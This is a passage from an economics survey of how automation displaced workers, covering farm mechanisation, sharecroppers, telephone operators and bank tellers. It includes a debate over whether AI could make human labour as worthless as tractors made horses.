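Countries differed widely in how farm employment shrank. In Brazil, men of every generation left farming as they got older. In Indonesia, men who had started in farming mostly stayed, and the sector shrank because each new generation was less likely to join it. Averaged over the 52 countries, agriculture's share of employment fell by 2.1 percent a year, and new generations accounted for 56 percent of the fall. That figure is probably too high, because older men find it harder to change jobs and the simple method counts their immobility as a difference between generations. Adjusting for age lowers it to 38 percent.

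In *Structural Transformation by Cohort*, Schoellman and Hobijn (2017) attributed more than half of the movement of workers between the main sectors in 47 countries to new generations. Within a generation, half of the switching had happened by age 30 and most of it by 40. A farm worker who lost his job at 45 and looked for work in another sector was therefore attempting a move that few people his age make.

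Schooling explains part of the difference between generations. Porzio and colleagues found that a generation with one more year of schooling had about 10 percent less farm employment. They also looked at sudden changes in schooling that had little to do with the demand for farm workers, because better-educated generations might have avoided farming for some other reason. They studied 33 extensions of compulsory education and 77 political upheavals. Where a reform raised schooling, the children it affected were less likely to farm as adults. In Mozambique, schooling stagnated for children who reached school age during the war of independence, from 1964 to 1975, and more of them became farmers than the earlier trend would have predicted.

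When rising education leaves fewer people wanting farm work, farms have to pay more, which keeps some workers on the land. Allowing for this, Porzio and colleagues estimate that education accounts for about a fifth of the move out of agriculture.

These studies record where people work but not whether they are glad to be there. In the data, a young man who became a clerk because he had finished high school looks the same as one who became a day labourer because a landowner had bought a tractor and no longer needed his family.

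### What happened to the farm workers themselves

Eisner (2021), in *Essays on Labor and Employment in the Macroeconomy*, linked the 1910 census records of men in the American Midwest to their 1930 records and compared counties that took up tractors quickly with counties that did not. Men who were already adult farm workers in 1910 were less likely to have a job in 1930 if they lived where tractors had spread. Most of the difference came from men who had left the labour force altogether, and there was no strong evidence that they had moved away to look for work. When she followed men to 1940, the employment gap was smaller but had not disappeared.

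In counties where tractors spread, however, boys who were under 18 and living on farms in 1910 were more likely than farm boys in other counties to be working in agriculture twenty years later, and slightly more likely to have a job of any kind. Eisner concludes that the tractor called for new skills, which boys learned as they grew up and older men did not. So farms in these counties still needed workers, but fewer of those who had learned to work with horses.

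An earlier draft, Eisner (2019), measured the effect of tractors on whole communities. For every ten farm residents whom tractors were likely to affect, five had moved off the farm by 1940, while local manufacturing gained two jobs. Factories therefore absorbed some of the people who left, but far from all of them.

French (2022), in *Essays in Labor Economics*, instead compared farmers with the labourers they hired. He used the ruggedness of farmland to separate the effect of machines from other influences, because large machines work badly on rugged land. Before tractors arrived, rugged counties had been no less productive than flat ones. In counties that mechanised more, hired workers left agriculture while farmers stayed, and output per person working on the land rose. The hired workers who left tended to end up in worse-paid occupations than other people who left farming.

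Neither effect faded with time. The children of farmers in the more mechanised counties earned more outside agriculture than their peers elsewhere, and the children of hired workers who had left the land earned less. French fitted a model to these results and estimates that mechanisation left 16 percent of workers worse off over their whole lives, and that their combined loss was 11 percent of the winners' total gain. His results also complicate the idea that entrants do well when incumbents do badly, because these children were entrants and their earnings depended on whether their fathers had been farmers or hired workers.

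### Sharecroppers and the cotton picker

Tractors came late to the cotton South. In 1940 fewer than 4 percent of farms in Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee had one, compared with 45 percent in the farm states from Missouri to the Dakotas. Sharecroppers worked much of the South's cotton land. They were landless families who farmed a landowner's plot in return for part of the crop, usually with the landowner's mule and tools.

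The harvest protected cotton workers' jobs for a time. A tractor could plough a cotton field, but people still had to pick the cotton by hand. A planter who sent families away in spring might find nobody to pick in autumn, so planters had a reason to keep more people than they needed for most of the year. After the Second World War, mechanical pickers took over the harvest too, and millions of cotton workers, many of them Black, left the fields.

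Sharecroppers had poor prospects of finding other work. *The Machine That Killed King Cotton*, a popular history in Invention & Technology, describes children as young as ten picking 150 pounds of cotton a day for a dollar or less, in a region that offered poor families little education. Segregation kept Black Southerners out of many of the better local jobs and put their children in the worst-funded schools. These families were denied the schooling that may be what a generation most needs to move from farm work into better jobs.

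More than four million Black Southerners moved to the North and West between 1940 and 1970, many of them to cities such as Chicago, Detroit and Los Angeles. Historians disagree about whether machines drove them out or better wages drew them away. Holley (2000), in *The Second Great Emancipation*, argues that workers in the Delta lands of Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi left first, and planters then bought machines to replace them. Jerome (2020), who studied the Mississippi Delta between 1942 and 1955, also describes planters turning to machinery because Black workers' departure had made labour expensive.

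In *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, Grove and Heinicke reach the opposite conclusion for twelve cotton states between 1949 and 1964. They find that machines, government farm programmes, falling cotton prices and higher wages elsewhere all contributed, but that hand picking ended mainly because farmers wanted fewer pickers.

The dates partly reconcile them. During the war, factories were short of workers and a sharecropper could leave for a much better wage, which raised labour costs for planters. Once planters had bought machines, the sharecroppers who remained faced a different choice. A family that left in 1943 for a shipyard job and a family that left in 1958 because the landowner no longer wanted pickers both appear in the statistics as migrants, but only the second was displaced. This change probably came at different times in different parts of the South.

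Families who stayed got by on seasonal day work, such as hoeing weeds or picking what the machines had missed, and on relief, often surplus food from the federal government. When Senators Robert Kennedy and Joseph Clark toured the Mississippi Delta in April 1967, they met families with almost no cash income. Some could not afford food stamps, which the poor then had to buy.

### When a horse no longer earns its keep

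A farm horse earned its owner money as long as its work was worth more than its feed and care. Suppose a horse works 1,000 hours a year and farmers will pay 14 cents an hour, making a year's work worth $140. Feed and care cost $100 a year, so the owner earns $40 a year, or $400 over ten working years, ignoring interest. Raising a foal to working age costs about $350, so breeders can make a small profit.

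A tractor now becomes available that does the work of ten horses and costs $1.20 an hour, including its purchase price. Nobody will pay more than 12 cents for an hour of horse work, because a tractor can do the same work for that. When later models cost 80 cents an hour, the limit drops to 8 cents. Feed also gets cheaper, because fewer horses eat it.

| | Before the tractor | Early tractor | Better tractor |
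|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an hour of horse work | 14 cents | 12 cents | 8 cents |
| Value of a year's work | $140 | $120 | $80 |
| Feed and care for a year | $100 | $95 | $85 |
| Left for the owner each year | $40 | $25 | −$5 |
| Left over ten working years | $400 | $250 | a loss |

The early tractor does not put working horses out of a job. A farmer who already owns a horse still makes $25 a year from it, so he has good reason to keep it. But a horse costs about $350 to raise and nobody will pay more than $250 for one, so breeders stop breeding them. With the better tractor, the owner loses $5 a year by keeping a horse, even though it is as strong as before. It could keep working only if it ate less than it needed.

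A mature horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915, after adjusting for inflation. Lower prices for horses and hay helped horses compete with tractors, which is one reason farms kept both for decades. But a horse's price can't fall below zero, and the owner of a worthless horse still has to feed it. Olmstead and Rhode found that breeding fell along with the ratio of the price of mature horses to the cost of raising colts. Economists use a similar ratio, called Tobin's q, to judge whether a firm should build new equipment.

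Most of the decline, then, came from a drop in births. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6 percent, and many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor because they were fond of them. Horse numbers fell sooner in towns, and the number of horses off the farm in the United States dropped from about 3.5 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

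Horses eventually found one new role, in recreation. By 1999 it accounted for nearly all of the country's 5.3 million horses, which were about a fifth as many as farms alone had kept in 1918.

### Could the same thing happen to people?

In the early 1980s the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief expected computers and robots to reduce the role of human labour, much as tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of the horse. A person, like a horse, has a minimum cost of upkeep. When a machine can do the same work, its cost limits what an employer will pay a person, and that limit could fall below the person's cost of upkeep.

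The comparison between horses and workers fails in one respect. Owners bred horses for profit, so when horses became unprofitable, owners bred fewer and the number of horses soon fell. People have children for other reasons, so if their labour lost its value, there would be just as many people, with less to live on.

In *What About The Horses?*, the economist and blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) responds to the comparison between workers and horses. He first argues that people and AI are much less alike than horses and engines were. Two inputs are perfect substitutes only if one replaces the other at the same rate in every task. If an AI system can replace 1,000 programmers but only two economists, people have a comparative advantage in economics. He says engines beat horses by about the same margin at everything, so horses had nothing to specialise in.

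The history of the tractor does not support Tabarrok on this point. The early tractor was good at ploughing, useless for weeding row crops and poor at hauling, so farmers divided the work between tractors and horses. As late as 1940, four-fifths of the farms that had a tractor also kept horses or mules. Horses specialised for about twenty years, until engineers had built tractors that could do the remaining jobs. The need for hand picking protected sharecroppers in the same way until the mechanical picker arrived. A machine that does some jobs well and others badly leaves work for people, but how much work, and for how long, depends on what the machine can do and how fast it is improving. Tabarrok accepts part of this, saying he would worry if robots improved a great deal while AI's intelligence stagnated, because that would bring machines closer to being perfect substitutes for people. He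 also concedes that people could produce more and still earn less if automation made the things they produce cheap enough.

People can also learn. Tabarrok says farmers still earn a good living, even though food has become so cheap, because a farmer, unlike a horse, can drive a tractor. Horses could work with some new machines, such as the mowers and reapers of the nineteenth century, and selective breeding made them heavier and stronger, but they could never move to a new kind of work that needed understanding. The evidence from farming supports this reply for the young, such as the Midwestern boys who grew up with tractors and the generations who stayed longer at school, but much less for men who were already adults when the tractor came.

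Learning also helps only if the new work needs a person. People had to drive the tractors and keep the accounts of the firms that made them. Tabarrok expects people to move up to directing AI systems, as a professor directs research assistants. That would work as long as people direct them better, or more cheaply, than another AI system could. A machine that can learn new jobs as quickly as people do would weaken the advantage that helped the farmers' sons find new work. Tabarrok also says that investors will supply workers with more equipment, which should raise their output. Investors would do so only while equipping a worker was at least as profitable as building a machine that needed no worker.

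Workers also differ from horses in that they buy things, often from each other. When tractors made food cheaper, families spent the savings on goods and services that other people produced, and none of it on things that horses could provide. Tabarrok expects the gains from AI to go to human workers too, because people spend little of their income on things that automation has made almost free and much more on things like restaurant meals and health care. This argument also depends on what the machine can do, though less completely. If AI could provide health care as well, the money would reach human workers only where customers wanted a person for their own sake, as they may with live music or handmade furniture. Riding horses have a market of this kind, but it is much smaller than the one horses lost. Tabarrok himself suggests that people might come to spend most of their money on status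 goods that only AI can make, perhaps inside virtual worlds.

People with land and materials could in theory ignore the machines and trade among themselves, growing food for one another and cutting one another's hair. But the acres that had fed horses went to dairy cows, beef cattle and food crops because those uses paid better, and a sharecropper who wanted to go on growing food by hand had no land.

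Ownership is the only reply that does not depend on what the machine can do. A horse's owner kept everything the horse earned, so the horse had no savings or property to live on when its earnings fell below the cost of its feed. A person who owns land or shares can live on the income from them even if nobody will pay for their work, and that income is likely to grow as machines become more productive. Tabarrok points out that people will own the AI systems and decide how to spend what the systems earn.

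Who gained from mechanisation depended heavily on who owned property. Mechanisation raised output per worker for the farmers French studied but pushed their hired men into worse-paid jobs. Sharecroppers owned almost nothing that a tractor could make more valuable. People without property can still vote for taxes and benefits that give them a share of the gains, but most Black adults in Mississippi could not vote until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965. By then, machines were already harvesting most of the cotton.

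## Telephone operators and automatic switching, 1920–1940

Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, converted more than half of its network from manual to automatic switching. An operator could lose her work in a few minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday, when technicians cut the wires to her switchboard and connected them to a machine. Cities converted in different years, so economists can compare what happened to operators, and to the younger women who would otherwise have become operators, with what happened in cities that still had manual switchboards.

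### What operators did and what the dial replaced

Each subscriber's line ran to a switchboard at a local exchange, where an operator connected calls by plugging wires into jacks. Telephone companies first hired men and boys. From 1878 they turned to women, whom they considered more polite, patient and reliable and could pay less, according to the Richmond Fed. By the early 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up about half of its workforce. About 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were operators. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940.

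Former operators remembered the job as better paid and more interesting than factory work, but connecting calls at high speed for hours was exhausting. Up to 40 percent of operators left each year, so many women passed through the job. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14 percent of white women born in the United States around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

Automatic switching required a telephone with a dial. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved selectors at the exchange until they connected the caller to the right line. AT&T expected the equipment to cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 percent. Operators still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls, but this work needed more experience and usually went to older women. Young, white, American-born women made up 69 percent of the industry's operators in 1920 and 28 percent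 in 1940.

### How the comparison works

AT&T's regional companies decided when to convert each exchange. Larger cities generally went first, but similar cities sometimes converted many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not get it until March 1939. Young women in Lowell in 1930 therefore give some idea of how those in Lawrence would have fared if their city had kept manual switchboards.

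Feigenbaum and Gross used an AT&T document and more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers to date the conversions. Their main sample has 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people in 1920, and 261 of them had converted by 1940. Larger cities usually converted one exchange at a time, so the researchers analysed them separately and found similar results.

They studied entrants using complete census counts from 1910 to 1940. They compared how work changed among women aged 16 to 25 after a city converted with the change in unconverted cities, allowing for different trends in large and small cities. If AT&T automated where workers were already scarce, the adjustment would look easier than it was. But young women's employment had not been growing unusually fast in these cities beforehand, and the results did not change when they allowed for expected job growth.

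To study incumbent operators, the two economists had to find the same women in the census ten years later, when many had married and changed their names. They traced about 27,500 operators over a decade using FamilySearch, a public genealogy site where people attach census records to their relatives' pages. They then compared the operators with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods. Women whose descendants research family history are not a random sample, so the economists weighted the records to make them more representative.

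### What happened to the operators

The table compares operators in cities that converted to automatic switching with operators in cities that did not, ten years later. Differences are in percentage points and are adjusted for changes among similar working women nearby.

| Outcome ten years later | All ages | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | −8.7 | −5.0 | −7.4 | −13.9 |
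| In any paid work | −4.2 | −4.1 | −2.6 | −6.6 |
| In a lower-paid occupation than before, if working | +10.5 | +7.4 | +12.5 | +9.0 |

The estimated effect of conversion to automatic switching on paid work for women aged 21 to 25 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Older operators lost the most. For every 100 operators aged 26 or over, conversion meant that about 14 fewer were still working as operators a decade later, and about 7 fewer were in any paid work.

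These averages include every woman who was an operator at the time of the census, and many would have left the job anyway. The effect on women who wanted to stay must have been considerably larger.

Operators who were still working were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than the occupations of comparable operators elsewhere. This estimate uses each occupation's typical earnings in 1940, because earlier censuses did not record wages. It therefore does not capture pay cuts within the same occupation.

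Few displaced operators found other jobs in the telephone industry. Conversion to automatic switching raised the share in other telephone jobs by only about one percentage point, and it did not clearly increase the overall share running switchboards for other employers, such as hotels and hospitals. Some women, especially older ones, moved away.

In a smaller survey, Ethel Best of the US Department of Labor's Women's Bureau reported in 1933 on 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries, including ten in shops and eight in offices. The other 27 were in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and then earned less, even though telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find them jobs.

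### What happened to the women who came after them

The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city converted to automatic switching, and it did not recover. This removed between 1.5 and 2 percent of young women's jobs. Yet the share of young women in work, about 40 percent on average, barely changed, rising by 0.03 percentage points. Young women did not stay in school or marry at higher rates, and the cities kept growing.

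Full reabsorption fits the data best, but by the usual statistical standard Feigenbaum and Gross cannot quite exclude the possibility that young women's employment fell by the full number of lost jobs. Those jobs amounted to 0.66 percent of all young women, whether or not they worked. The margin of error around the estimated change in employment runs from a fall of about 0.8 percentage points to a rise of about 0.9.

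The jobs that grew provide stronger evidence. Among working women aged 16 to 25, the share employed as operators fell by 1.51 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.81 points and the share in typing, stenography and secretarial work rose by 0.52. The combined share of other occupations had to rise because the shares add up to 100 percent. But if would-be operators had spread across other occupations in proportion to each occupation's size, the restaurant share would have risen by only 0.06 points and the secretarial share by 0.18.

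The youngest women, aged 16 to 20, did somewhat worse. They went mainly into restaurant work, and the typical pay of their age group's occupations fell by about 2 percent. Women aged 21 to 25 found more office work, and the typical pay of their occupations hardly changed.

### Why other employers hired them

In the task framework, dial switching looks like a bad kind of automation for workers because it removed many jobs and did little for the rest of the economy. AT&T usually raised its charges when a city converted. Feigenbaum and Gross calculate in a 2022 draft that dialling saved about 1.4 hours a year per business telephone. The new machines needed technicians, but nearly all were men. Electricity and cars were also spreading, but the numbers of electricians, mechanics and lorry drivers did not jump when cities converted. These facts do not explain why young women kept finding work.

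Falling wages may also explain why employers hired more women. Wage data from the 1940 census show no clear fall, but the test could have missed a change of up to 10 percent. If employers hire 0.5 percent more women for every 1 percent drop in pay, a pay cut of only 3 percent would create jobs for an extra 1.5 percent of young women, and this test could not detect a cut that small.

The evidence mostly suggests that would-be operators did not push other people out of their jobs, because young white women's share of the jobs in the occupations they entered did not rise. The one exception in the draft is a weak sign that Black women lost restaurant work. In the draft's estimates, the total number of typists, stenographers and secretaries rose by about 6 percent after conversion, while the number of restaurant workers rose by only 2 percent, which could be chance. The evidence that employers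 created additional jobs is therefore stronger for offices than for restaurants.

Feigenbaum and Gross favour the explanation that employers developed new uses for workers who had become easier to hire, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory predicts. A doctor, for example, might start employing a stenographer to take notes on patients, a new role within an existing occupation. Most of the growth in secretarial work after conversion came in local industries that had not previously employed such workers. But lawyers and doctors may have wanted typists all along and been unable to compete with the telephone company for them.

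Newspaper help-wanted advertisements give mixed support. In the draft, advertisements for typists and waitresses rose by nearly 20 percent after conversion, but those for stenographers and secretaries did not. Nobody has records of the tasks these women did, so the argument depends partly on ruling out other explanations. One of these, a small fall in wages, has not been ruled out. Still, lower wages alone do not easily explain why jobs appeared in offices that had never had a typist.

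### Where fewer women found work

The draft also divides cities into four equal groups, first by manufacturing's share of employment and then by how badly the Great Depression hit them. The figures are changes after conversion in the percentage of young women who were working.

| Group of cities | By manufacturing share | By severity of the Depression |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +2.0 | +1.5 |
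| Second quarter | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Third quarter | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Highest quarter | −0.6 | −2.0 |

Manufacturers mostly employed men, so a factory town had fewer employers likely to create new jobs for young women. During the Depression, firms short of customers had little reason to create jobs for anyone. Farm workers looking for other work in the 1930s faced the same problem.

The sizes of these effects should be interpreted with caution. A fall of 2 points is three times the 0.66 points of operator jobs that conversion removed, so lost switchboard work cannot directly account for all of it. The steady worsening down the column of Depression figures is more informative than any single number.

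### What made this a favourable case

At most about one in fifty jobs held by young women disappeared, and the jobs that replaced them used similar abilities. A good operator could write legibly, work quickly and deal politely with strangers, all of which helped in an office. The pay was also similar. In a survey of large cities in the mid-1920s, the median switchboard operator earned about $22 a week, an experienced typist $20.50 and a junior stenographer $21. Office work was growing anyway. White-collar jobs employed about 20 percent of women working outside farming in 1900 and nearly 50 percent in 1950. Young white women had access to many of these jobs, but employers kept Black women out of much office work.

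High turnover also limited dismissals. Preparing an exchange for dial service usually took two to three years. Suppose an exchange has 100 operators, 40 percent leave each year, and it will need 20 after conversion. If the company fills vacancies with temporary staff, only 36 of the original operators remain after two years and 22 after three, so it can convert while dismissing few permanent staff. But the women who remain are likely to be those who had hoped to make a career of the job, which is consistent with the larger losses among older operators.

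Operators who were able to move could still look for the same work elsewhere, because national demand had not collapsed. The telephone industry employed 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, because the network grew even as machines took over local calls. ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article in an online engineering encyclopedia, puts the peak at more than 350,000 operators in the late 1940s.

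### Why AT&T took most of a century to automate

Inventors had a working idea for mechanical switching in 1889. AT&T opened its first dial service in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and converted its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why the change took so long. The usual obstacles don't seem sufficient to explain the delay, because AT&T had plenty of money, made its own equipment and knew about the technology.

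Part of their answer is that connecting calls was tied to almost everything else the company did. AT&T had designed its buildings, equipment, prices, billing and customer service around operators. Before a machine could replace them, the company had to change these arrangements and adapt the machine to the business. Subscribers also needed new telephones, new directories and instructions on how to dial.

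Market size also helps explain the delay in converting to automatic switching. Each new subscriber adds a possible connection to every existing one, so an exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible pairs and one with 10,000 has about 50 million. Manual switching therefore became much harder to manage in large cities, where automatic equipment saved the most. In small towns, operators coped well, and the equipment did not pay for itself until it improved or the town grew. The Depression and wartime copper shortages slowed conversion further, but not for long enough to explain the whole delay.

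The Richmond Fed notes that small rural companies outside AT&T automated before the Bell companies in the big cities did. They may have moved earlier because they had less to rearrange. Market size therefore explains AT&T's choices better than it explains those of the whole industry.

Feigenbaum and Gross expect many uses of AI to face similar difficulties, because a machine that can do one task may be of little use until a firm reorganises the tasks around it. For telephone operators, this kind of delay spread the losses over six decades, although congressional hearings around 1940 had raised the prospect of complete mechanisation within a few years. But the slow national pace did not help the women at any one exchange once their own city converted.

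## Bank tellers, radiologists and machines that do part of a job

The telephone dial took over almost everything a local operator did. More often, a machine takes over only some of a job's tasks. For years, bank tellers were the standard example of an occupation that grew after a machine took over part of it, but their numbers have since fallen by more than a third. People now more often cite radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans.

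### How much more customers have to buy

When a product takes half as much labour to make as before, employment holds steady only if customers buy twice as much of it. Whether they do depends on demand elasticity and on how much of the cost saving producers pass on in lower prices.

Suppose two workshops each employ 100 people and charge $100 for a piece of work. One frames pictures, with a demand elasticity of 1.5, and the other carves headstones, with an elasticity of only 0.5 because the number of deaths limits demand. New tools halve the labour in each piece. If wages are the only cost and competition forces both owners to pass on the whole saving, the price drops to $50. Elasticity describes the effect of a one percent price change, and these effects compound, so halving the price multiplies sales by 2 raised to the power of the elasticity. The framing workshop sells 2.83 times as much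 and needs 141 people, while the headstone workshop sells 1.41 times as much and needs 71.

Most firms also pay for materials and rent. If wages make up only half the price, halving the labour cuts the price by at most a quarter, and then even the framers lose jobs.

| | New price | Framers needed | Headstone carvers needed | Elasticity that would keep all 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages are the only cost, whole saving passed on | $50.00 | 141 | 71 | 1.0 |
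| Wages are half the cost, whole saving passed on | $75.00 | 77 | 58 | 2.4 |
| Wages are half the cost, half the saving passed on | $87.50 | 61 | 53 | 5.2 |

The rule economists often cite, that automation adds jobs in an industry when elasticity is above 1, holds only in the first row. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, derives it in *AI and Jobs: The Role of Demand* (2018). If A is output per worker and w is the wage, the price is w/A and employment is the quantity sold divided by A. A one percent rise in A then changes employment by ε − 1 percent, where ε is the elasticity. The rule also assumes that people still do part of the work. If a machine does all of it, extra sales create no jobs in that occupation.

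### Why jobs in cotton, steel and cars rose and then fell

The elasticity of demand changes as a product gets cheaper. Output per hour in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills needed more workers. Later, productivity kept rising but jobs disappeared. Mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. In steel, the number fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000.

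Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. He attributes the decline to people having many uses for a product and valuing some more than others. When cloth is expensive, a family buys only the clothes it needs most. As the price falls it buys more clothes, and then curtains. Eventually the family has about as much cloth as it wants, and buys very little more if the price falls again.

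Suppose, as in one of the demand curves that Bessen considers, that the quantity people buy at a price of p dollars is proportional to e^(−p/10). The elasticity is then p/10, which is 4 at a price of $40 but only 0.25 at $2.50. If the price starts at $40 and halves each time the labour per yard halves, employment rises from 20 to 74 to 100, its peak, and then falls to 82, 53 and 30. The technical improvement is the same size each time, but the first more than triples the number of jobs and the last removes over 40 percent of them.

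Bessen's curves closely fit the history of all three industries, apart from some years of depression and war, until imports took further jobs in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995. Many curves can be made to fit a smooth, century-long trend, so the close fit is not strong evidence. But the basic claim, that demand grew faster than productivity at first and more slowly later, follows almost directly from the output and employment figures.

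The growth lasted for decades, long enough for many workers to spend their whole careers in an expanding industry. Those who joined near the end had to look for work elsewhere. Bessen (2019) warns in *Automation and Jobs*, a later version of the research, that workers may have to make disruptive moves into new industries and occupations even if automation never causes mass unemployment.

### Cash machines and bank branches

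American banks began installing ATMs in the 1970s. The machines took over cash withdrawals and deposits, which were among a teller's most common tasks. But teller jobs did not decline as the machines spread (Bessen 2015, *Tellers, toil and technology*). The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. This made a branch cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them to compete for customers. The number of urban branches rose by 43 percent.

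Those two figures imply a small fall in urban teller employment. A hundred branches with 20 tellers each employ 2,000 people, while 143 branches with 13 each employ 1,859, or 7 percent fewer. Banks would have had to open 54 percent more branches to keep the same number of urban tellers. Nationally, however, the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine*. Official counts quoted by the trade site ATM Marketplace also show growth, from 453,150 in 1999 to 556,320 in 2010.

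Banks had other reasons to open branches besides lower running costs. Many states had restricted where a bank could have branches, and lawmakers relaxed these limits in the 1980s and 1990s. This appears to have increased the number of branches, according to *Branch Banking Remains Prevalent Despite the Growth of Online and Mobile Banking* (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, 2015). Population growth also added customers. From 1980, Congress phased out the ceiling on the interest that banks could pay, which set off fierce competition for depositors, according to *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology* (Morisi, 1996).

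The effect of cash machines on teller jobs depends on how many branches banks would have opened without them. Suppose deregulation and population growth would have produced the same 43 percent increase in urban branches anyway, each with 20 tellers. Then the 1,859 tellers in the example should be compared with 2,860, and the machines removed about a third of the jobs that would otherwise have existed. If banks opened the new branches only because the machines had made branches cheaper to run, the machines removed just 7 percent. The true figure is probably in between, since a bank has more reason to use a new freedom to open branches when each one costs less. Either way, the history shows that an occupation can survive the automation of its main task, but it is much weaker evidence that the machines created teller jobs.

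Other bank jobs were already declining. *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (Craig 1997) reports that total employment in American banking peaked at about 1.5 million in 1989 and had fallen by more than 6 percent by 1996. Craig blamed machines, including cheque scanners and bookkeeping software as well as ATMs. Demand for banking was growing, and mergers, after allowing for other influences, cut employment by only 1 or 2 percent at the banks involved. Morisi gave mergers and bank failures more weight. These figures cover everyone who worked at a bank, so they are compatible with teller numbers growing while back offices shrank.

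Craig also used a household survey to see what had happened to people who had worked mainly in banking the year before. On average between 1988 and 1996, 78 percent were still in banking, 13.5 percent had jobs in other industries, 6 percent had left the labour force and about 2 percent were unemployed. The number of banking jobs was falling by about 1 percent a year, far more slowly than people were leaving them. But more than half of the unemployed had been out of work for at least six months, and the survey does not show how much those who changed industry earned.

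### Mobile banking and the fall in teller jobs

The growth did not last. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 544,150 tellers in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* and 340,820 in May 2023, a fall of 37 percent. Its latest figure, in *Tellers*, is 339,200 for 2025, and it projects 294,500 for 2035.

Cash machines partly complemented tellers, because they made branches cheaper to run and so more profitable, while customers still came in for many other things. Mobile banking is mainly a substitute for the branch, since customers who can check a balance, send money and deposit a cheque by phone have much less reason to visit one.

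Jiang, Yu and Zhang (2026) measured this effect in *Bank competition amid digital disruption* by comparing American counties that got 3G mobile networks at different times. In an earlier draft, they found that full 3G coverage reduced the number of branches in a county by 1.4 percent, and that more than twice as many branches closed in counties with younger populations. Banks that had relied least on branches cut their branch networks by 4 percent. Mobile companies might have built networks first in places where branches were going to close anyway, so the economists also used differences in how often lightning strikes. Frequent strikes make a mobile network expensive to maintain and slowed the arrival of 3G, but should not otherwise affect a bank's branches. The results held in this second analysis.

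A 1.4 percent drop in branches cannot explain a 37 percent drop in tellers. The study covers the arrival of 3G but not everything that people later learned to do on their phones. Each branch also needs fewer tellers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects this to continue, as newer ATMs issue debit cards and video kiosks let one teller serve customers in several places.

If the Bureau's projection is right, few of the remaining tellers would have to lose their jobs, because banks would cut about 4,500 posts a year but still hire 26,800 people a year to replace tellers who leave. The decline would mostly mean fewer openings for entrants, who need only a high-school diploma and some training on the job. Tellers who do lose their jobs have mixed prospects. The median wage in 2025 was $43,030 for tellers, $44,770 for customer service representatives and $32,880 for cashiers. Loan officers had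 a median wage of $76,690, but they usually need a university degree.

### When the last human task becomes more valuable

Bessen also argued that cash machines changed tellers' value to banks. With less cash to count, tellers could spend more time with customers, especially small businesses, and sell them other services. Some tasks in a job can become more valuable because a machine has taken over the others.

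In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer described production in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the value of the rest. He called it O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

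Suppose an analyst spends eight hours on a report, four gathering data and four interpreting it. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it divided by ten, and the report is worth $1,000 multiplied by both qualities. Working alone, the analyst produces a report worth 0.4 × 0.4 × $1,000, or $160. If software gathers the data at the same quality, 0.4, and the analyst spends all eight hours interpreting it, the report is worth 0.4 × 0.8 × $1,000, or $320. Leaving aside the cost of the software, the analyst is now twice as valuable to the employer.

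The software does not have to be as good as the analyst. At any quality above 0.2, the report is worth more than $160 because the analyst has more time to interpret. Below 0.2, the employer has no use for the software. Software could therefore improve steadily for years without changing the job, and then take over half of it at once. Gans and Goldfarb find that adoption can be abrupt in this way, and that a firm may need to automate several tasks together before any of the automation is profitable.

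The analyst's advantage lasts only until software can interpret too. If it does so at a quality of 0.6, the two programs produce a $240 report by themselves, and the analyst adds $80. At 0.8, the analyst adds nothing. Workers may thus earn the most just before their last task is automated. Allen's account of the handloom weavers is similar, since their high earnings gave mill owners a stronger reason to replace them.

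Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual indices of AI exposure, which add up how much of a job machines can do, overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way. That seems right for many professional jobs but less so for a clerk who files forms and answers the phone, since filing faster does not make a phone call more valuable. The argument also covers only what one worker is worth, and the number of workers an employer needs still depends on how much more customers buy.

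### Radiologists ten years after the forecast

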